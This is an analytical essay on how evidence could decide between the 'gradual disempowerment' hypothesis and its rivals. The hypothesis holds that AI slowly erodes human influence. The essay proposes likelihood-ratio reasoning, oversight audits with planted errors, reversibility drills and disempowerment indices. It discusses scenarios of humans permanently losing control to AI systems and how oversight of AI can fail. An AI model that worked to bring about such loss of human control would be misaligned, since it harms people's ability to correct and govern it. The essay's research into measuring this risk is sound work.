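Anthropic at least wrote down its threshold before the evidence came in. Most people who argue about the erosion hypothesis have not said in advance what would change their minds, and Kulveit and colleagues list the point at which human influence becomes critically compromised as an open question. Without such commitments, it is hard to tell which side a new fact supports. Many of the facts that sceptics cite would also be expected in the early decades of erosion if the hypothesis were true.

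### Why prosperity and working elections settle little

Rising incomes and contented voters over the next few years would fit both the erosion hypothesis and the replies to it. Kulveit and colleagues expect relative disempowerment to come with strong growth and apparent prosperity, which could hide people's shrinking share of influence. David Duvenaud thinks this phase could last a long time. In the Wiblin interview, he describes people enjoying luxury apartments while the machine economy grows around them, and he expects politicians with AI advisers to represent voters better at first.

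Laws and elections can also survive the erosion. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a future, set around 2049, in which elections continue while representatives approve whatever algorithms recommend. Governments rush emergency relief to industries that visibly collapse, but neglect the slower loss of people's economic role. This kind of erosion could therefore continue even if governments handled a series of crises well.

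Slow adoption is only weak evidence against the erosion hypothesis, because the hypothesis has no timetable. If most firms still make little use of AI in 2030, erosion may not have started yet. Supporters could make their claim easier to test by linking erosion to how much an organisation has automated rather than to a date. Researchers could then compare a tax office that automates most of its decisions with one that automates few, without waiting until 2050. This would test only part of the hypothesis, since even the most automated office today operates in a society that still needs people.

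### How much an observation should change someone's mind

Statisticians use the likelihood ratio to measure how well an observation separates two views. The ratio is the probability of the observation if one view is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. Multiplying an observer's earlier odds by this ratio gives the odds the observer should hold afterwards.

An observer who thinks adaptation and erosion equally likely would learn little from a large bank publishing a detailed account of how it supervises its AI systems. Suppose the observer thought this 60 per cent likely if institutions are adapting and 50 per cent likely if influence is eroding. The odds would then move only to 1.2 to 1 (0.6/0.5), a 55 per cent probability of adaptation. Starting again from even odds, the observer would learn more if heavily automated hospitals turned out to correct harmful errors as quickly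 as other hospitals do. If the observer had thought this 70 per cent likely under adaptation and 20 per cent likely under erosion, the odds would move to 3.5 to 1, a 78 per cent probability of adaptation.

A good test can count for or against a view. If the automated hospitals are slower, the ratio is 0.3/0.8, and the odds become about 2.7 to 1 in favour of erosion. If the bank publishes nothing, the odds become only 1.25 to 1 in favour of erosion.

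Weak evidence adds up if the pieces are independent. Seven independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, are together slightly stronger evidence than one with a ratio of 3.5. But if seven banks publish similar accounts because the same regulator asked for them, the accounts aren't independent, and together they are little stronger as evidence than one of them alone.

Measurement errors weaken even a good test. Suppose researchers have an 80 per cent chance of reaching the right verdict on the hospitals, whether or not the hospitals differ. The probability that they report no difference is then 0.62 under adaptation and 0.32 under erosion, and the ratio of the two falls from 3.5 to 1.9.

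### Tests of the three replies

The table gives two tests for each reply. None would settle the dispute alone.

| Test | If the reply is right | If influence is eroding | Existing data | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation: how long correction takes | No longer in heavily automated organisations than in others | Longer as automation deepens | A few public inquiries and company incident reports | Cases still uncorrected, and failures nobody found |
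| Adaptation: whether costly limits survive competition | Rivals accept them or governments extend them | Exemptions, delays and repeal when rivals are close | EU duties due from December 2027, and company pledges | Limits that cost little, and bad rules that deserved repeal |
| Control: whether overseers catch AI's mistakes | They catch as many as before and somebody acts | They catch fewer, or nobody acts | Mostly short experiments | Better AI, which needs less correction |
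| Control: whether people can take a service back | Drills succeed, or employers repair the weaknesses | Human capacity shrinks and employers stop testing it | Cyberattacks that forced a return to manual work | Drills that staff expected |
| Precedent: whether displaced workers find new work | Employers need them elsewhere | Demand for people falls in most occupations | Employment statistics and forecasts | Recessions and ageing populations |
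| Precedent: whether people without economic leverage keep political influence | Policy still responds to them | They vote, but policy stops responding | Studies comparing public opinion with policy | Agreement between weak and powerful groups |

### Correction times and costly limits

Slower recovery was a warning sign in the correction model, but correction times are easy to mismeasure. Suppose that half of all harmful systems take one year to correct and the rest take nine, an average of five years, and that these times never change. A researcher who studies systems that began causing harm three years ago will find only the one-year corrections, and may conclude that institutions now correct harm five times faster. To avoid this, the researcher must include the systems that are still causing harm, as medical researchers include patients who are still alive when a trial ends.

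The researcher also needs a list of systems that was drawn up before anyone knew which ones were harmful, because records of corrections leave out failures nobody has noticed. The Dutch government's public register of its algorithms, which dates from 2022, might supply part of such a list. Even with the list, heavily automated agencies could look better at correcting errors than they are, if agencies automate their simplest work first and errors in that work are the quickest to fix.

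Limits on AI are a useful test of institutional resilience only if they require giving up something valuable and rivals are close enough to exploit them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the more value a limit sacrifices, the greater the incentive to get around it. If only some countries accept such limits, the countries whose people have the least influence may end up with the strongest economies.

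Costly restraint sometimes survives competition. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and nearly every country eventually joined. But manufacturers found substitutes fairly quickly, and the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. A rule that requires a person to consider each welfare decision is harder to protect in these ways, because its main drawback is the time the person takes. If the EU enforces its human-oversight duties against a profitable system while American and Chinese rivals go without them, that would be much better evidence for adaptation than passing the law was.

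### Whether overseers catch mistakes

In the RAND interview, Benjamin Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and whether an AI system's authority covers one task or many. He cares most about trends, because each act of delegation may make sense on its own.

Override rates alone can be misleading, because they can fall when an AI system improves even if officials oversee it as well as before. Suppose a system makes 10 mistakes in every 1,000 decisions and officials catch 80 per cent of them, so they override it 8 times. If a better version makes 1 mistake in every 1,000 decisions and officials still catch 80 per cent, they override it less than once per 1,000 decisions.

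*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* proposes testing overseers more directly, by giving them examples they ought to flag and seeing whether they do. Airports already use this method. Software adds pictures of weapons to some of the X-ray images security staff see, and undercover testers try to carry banned items through checkpoints. In 2015, ABC News reported that such testers had got mock explosives or banned weapons past American screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The government reassigned the head of the agency responsible, so a planted test can also prompt a correction.

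Planted cases can make overseers look better than they are, because people are better at finding things they see often. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that volunteers missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. An employer who plants a mistake in every tenth file may therefore learn little about how well staff catch real mistakes if those are much rarer.

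A commenter under the measurement post adds that oversight can fail after somebody notices the problem. Staff may say nothing because they fear legal liability, or the organisation may respond slowly to a correct warning. In both Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal, managers or officials set aside correct legal warnings, so a test that ended when an overseer raised the alarm would have missed the main failure. Testers should follow each planted case until somebody fixes it.

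### Whether people can take the work back

An organisation could carry out the reversibility test that Moon and Boudreaux recommend by running a drill in which people take a service back from AI. No organisation appears to have published results from such a drill.

Cyberattacks have forced organisations to do something similar. In March 2019, ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, spread through the computers of the Norwegian aluminium producer Norsk Hydro. The company refused to pay and switched some production lines to manual operation. The BBC reported that retired workers who knew the old methods came back to help in some places. This is encouraging evidence that an organisation can recover a skill it has stopped using, but recovery in those places depended on the retired workers being alive and willing to return.

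A drill could measure how much of the normal workload people can handle after a day and after a month without AI, and how many serious mistakes they make. It should come without warning, and switching to another company's AI should not count as success. Repeating it with different staff would show whether the knowledge depends on a few veterans.

The most informative observation here is what those in charge of an important public service do after a drill shows that it can no longer run without AI. If the control reply is right, we would expect them to pay to rebuild a fallback. If the erosion hypothesis is right, we would expect them to find that too expensive and stop holding drills. A decline in manual capacity would not by itself favour the erosion hypothesis, since few banks could keep their accounts on paper today and most people would regard that as progress.

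Drills would also help resolve an ambiguity in the control reply. When owners leave a harmful system running, an outsider often cannot tell whether they are unable to stop it or prefer not to. A successful drill shows that they are able to stop it.

### Work and political influence

The precedent reply depends on displaced people finding other work, as most eventually did after earlier waves of automation. Frazier and Turan (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss forecasts from Metaculus, a forecasting platform that Turan runs. The forecasts, which include a possible fall in overall employment by 2035, differ strikingly from the projections of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. By 2035, it should be clear which were closer. If employment does not fall, that will show that employers still need people, but not what happens to people's influence when employers stop needing them.

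To separate the replies from the erosion hypothesis, researchers need to know whether policy responds to people who have lost their leverage. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page ran a similar test on 1,779 American policy questions from 1981 to 2002. They compared what different groups wanted with what the government did. After accounting for what rich people and interest groups wanted, they found that average citizens had almost no independent influence.

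J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien dispute this. They found that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on nearly 90 per cent of policy questions. When they disagreed, the rich got their way 53 per cent of the time and the middle 47 per cent. People can thus get most of what they want because powerful people want it too, and researchers can measure their influence only when the two groups disagree. A study of workers displaced by AI would have to concentrate on questions on which they disagree with the owners of AI.

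Duvenaud predicts that politicians will promise to protect jobs and keep humans involved in decisions, but that competitive pressure will stop them from doing it effectively, whichever party wins. Politicians break promises for many other reasons, so researchers would need to compare these promises with others. Robert Thomson and colleagues have already checked how often governments in 12 countries kept more than 20,000 election promises. If governments keep promises to limit automation about as often as equally expensive promises on other subjects, that would count against Duvenaud's prediction. A much lower rate, in country after country, would support it.

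### Proposed measures and indices

Kulveit and colleagues propose measures for the economy, culture and politics. For the economy, they suggest recording AI's share of GDP separately from labour's and capital's, along with the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and the amount AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they suggest measuring the proportion of widely read or watched material that people made, and how common and how deep relationships between people and AI are. Their political measures include the complexity of legislation, AI's role in courts, policymaking and security, and how effectively democratic procedures influence outcomes. They would also track links between the three areas, such as AI's part in lobbying.

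Several of these observations would be hard to interpret. If competition makes AI very cheap, it could do 90 per cent of a law firm's work but account for only 5 per cent of the firm's costs, so AI's share of GDP would understate its role. Legislation was complicated long before AI, so longer statutes would not necessarily mean that AI has made the law incomprehensible.

More generally, most measures of adoption do not distinguish use that strengthens people from use that weakens them. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues, for example, that if AI wrote everybody's code, programmers would not necessarily have lost any important power. The post suggests adding interviews and checking whether people can predict what a system will do. Prediction matters because even control over a very powerful system would not be very empowering to someone who didn't know what the controls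 did.

Sharma and colleagues describe how individual cases might add up to the larger problem. Teams of people and AI might produce work that reflects human values less well than the work of people alone, but win customers because they are faster or more capable. Researchers could test both claims by comparing these teams' work with that of all-human teams and tracking which kind of team grows. Deference to AI would not be enough to show erosion, since a person can sensibly defer to good advice.

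Moon and Boudreaux's model includes three measures of who can decide an outcome by voting together, and these come closer to measuring influence than adoption figures do. Researchers could also use them to check whether the loss of influence is speeding up. But they would have to know how decisions are really made, because a committee's official membership may not show whose advice its members follow. Boudreaux said in June 2026 that RAND was developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making.

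Mathematical definitions of power can fail to separate control from good luck. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) sets four requirements for a measure of human power. The measure should not depend on a guess about what people are likely to want, should distinguish steering events from being lucky, should have meaningful values for zero and one, and should be able to express how much power somebody has lost. A well-known measure called POWER, developed by Alexander Turner and colleagues, fails the first two. A person who receives a generous income whatever they do scores highly on it despite controlling nothing.

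One could instead say that people have more power only when they can achieve everything they could before and something else. According to the paper, this kind of ranking avoids the other problems but leaves many situations impossible to compare. For example, it can't rank a change in which people gain a say over their schools but lose one over their hospitals, so it can't produce a single index.

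In August 2025, Duvenaud said that Deger Turan of Metaculus, one of his co-authors, was working with others on a Gradual Disempowerment Index. Duvenaud conceded that the claims it would track are vague and hard to turn into measurements, because somebody has to define what a group wants and what would have happened otherwise. In July 2026, Metaculus listed three indices, on the diffusion of AI, readiness for AGI by 2030 and threats to American democracy, but none on gradual disempowerment. *Tracking AI Influence*, an independent website, aims to collect indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and government. A rise in those indicators would not show whether people had lost influence or gained a useful tool.

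A disempowerment index might work like the democracy index. Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* describes the democracy index as a collection of 153 forecasting questions, such as whether a party will keep an opponent off the ballot in a state election in 2026. The index rises when forecasters raise the probabilities of such events. Anyone can inspect the questions, and a large crowd of forecasters limits the influence of any biased expert.

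But an index of this kind measures what forecasters expect. If *Gradual Disempowerment* convinced them, the index could rise before anything had happened, and citing the rise as evidence for the hypothesis would count the same argument twice. The questions become evidence only as the events they describe happen or fail to happen.

### Whether either side could be proved wrong

Critics can reasonably object that the erosion hypothesis fits almost any observation. Poverty would confirm it, but prosperity would not refute it, because a society that looks healthy in 2060 might still be on its way to losing control. The hypothesis is even harder to refute because its proponents claim only that erosion could become permanent.

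Suppose a supporter puts the chance of permanent disempowerment at 20 per cent and a sceptic puts it at 1 per cent. If humanity still clearly has control long after AI can do every job, the likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.80, or about 1.24 in the sceptic's favour, so even that outcome would barely separate the two views. Good outcomes count more heavily against more confident forecasts. Duvenaud puts the chance that almost everything he values will be destroyed by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent, counting abrupt as well as gradual causes. If that hasn't happened by then, the ratio will be about 4 in favour of the same sceptic.

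*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and no realistic means of restoring it will ever exist. A low level of influence at one moment meets only the first condition. A later recovery would show that the loss was not permanent, but no number of years without recovery can prove that recovery is impossible.

These are good reasons to distrust the broadest version of the hypothesis, but the mechanisms it proposes can be tested. If people with no economic leverage kept winning expensive policies that owners opposed, dependence on people would matter less than Kulveit and colleagues think. Their account of competition would be weaker if close rivals kept to burdensome limits for decades. Together, these results would remove most of the reasons for expecting this catastrophe, though neither would rule out every slow one.

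The adaptation reply has the same weakness. Its defenders can count a new law as adaptation, say that a parliament that does nothing hasn't adapted yet, and treat a scandal as the shock that will make it adapt. On this reading, "institutions will adapt" fits every outcome short of disaster. Jedlička adds to the problem when he says that the future may branch, reverse or change abruptly. He may well be right, but the more outcomes an account allows, the less support it gets from any one of them.

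A sceptic can avoid this by setting a deadline and saying what would count as correction. For example, they might predict that governments will compensate most of the people harmed by a faulty welfare system within five years of the first public evidence, even where AI makes nearly all the decisions. The Australian government's robodebt refunds would roughly pass this test, while the Dutch compensation scheme, with its long waits, would do much worse. A supporter of the erosion hypothesis could predict the opposite for the most automated agencies.

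### Whether the evidence could arrive in time

David Collingridge described the general difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new and easy to change, people cannot foresee its harms well enough to know what to change. By the time the harms are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is expensive and slow. For AI, the evidence of erosion might be clearest when people can do the least about it.

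The likelihood ratios affect how long it could take to decide between the replies and the erosion hypothesis. An observer who starts at even odds and receives one independent observation a year, each with a ratio of 1.2 in the same direction, needs 17 years to become 95 per cent sure. With a ratio of 3.5, the observer needs three years. Better tests would therefore save many years, if someone starts collecting the data soon.

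Attempts to find good early evidence about AI risk have had limited success. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an eight-week project in 2023 with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction). By the end, the median worried participant gave a 20 per cent chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.12 per cent. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would bring the two groups' forecasts closer. The answer to one of the best questions was expected to close only about 5 per cent of the gap.

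The two groups disagreed partly about how well society would respond to dangerous AI, which also divides supporters of the adaptation reply from its critics. The median worried participant expected that in 2045 AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Participants did not find most questions about AI's near-term economic effects informative. This gives some reason to doubt that the next few years of employment figures will settle the argument, although the project concerned existential catastrophe of every sort and involved only 22 people.

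McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, looked for better questions by interviewing 24 experts and superforecasters. They then asked eight superforecasters how much each answer would change their estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. One of the most informative questions was whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country would do at least one of the following:

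- freeze assets affecting at least 1 per cent of the population or 0.5 per cent of GDP for more than a year
- prevent at least 5 per cent of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election
- restrict the movement of more than 3 per cent of residents for at least three months
- limit internet access for more than 10 per cent of the population for at least three months
- legally restrict the access of more than 5 per cent of citizens to certain housing or jobs for at least a year

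On average, the superforecasters expected the answer to resolve 3.55 per cent of their uncertainty about extinction. That is small, but the best of the popular questions from existing forecasting platforms scored only 0.28 per cent.

The thresholds are admirably exact, but they suit a harsher process than relative disempowerment. Elections continue in the policy-myopia paper's scenario, and people's influence could decline while every answer remained no. Duvenaud expects governments to crack down on mass protest by unemployed citizens. That could change some answers to yes, but only after many people had lost their economic leverage. A dictator might also order an AI system to do one of these things, but that would be repression by a human still in charge.

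An early disaster could reduce the danger as well as reveal it. Some forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* expected warning events to lead governments to impose protective rules. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk of a deadly catastrophe because it leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. Faster progress would also leave less time to gather evidence about erosion, since a study that needs ten years of data on correction times is of little use if most of the automation happens in five.

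Governments can, however, act before they are 95 per cent sure. Suppose that a yearly drill costs an agency 1 per cent of its budget, and that being unable to take its work back from a faulty system would cost it half a year's budget. The drill pays for itself if it prevents that loss more than once in 50 years. It would be worthwhile even to an official who thinks permanent erosion very unlikely, because ordinary software failures and cyberattacks happen too. The drills would also produce some of the missing evidence while there were still people who knew the work.
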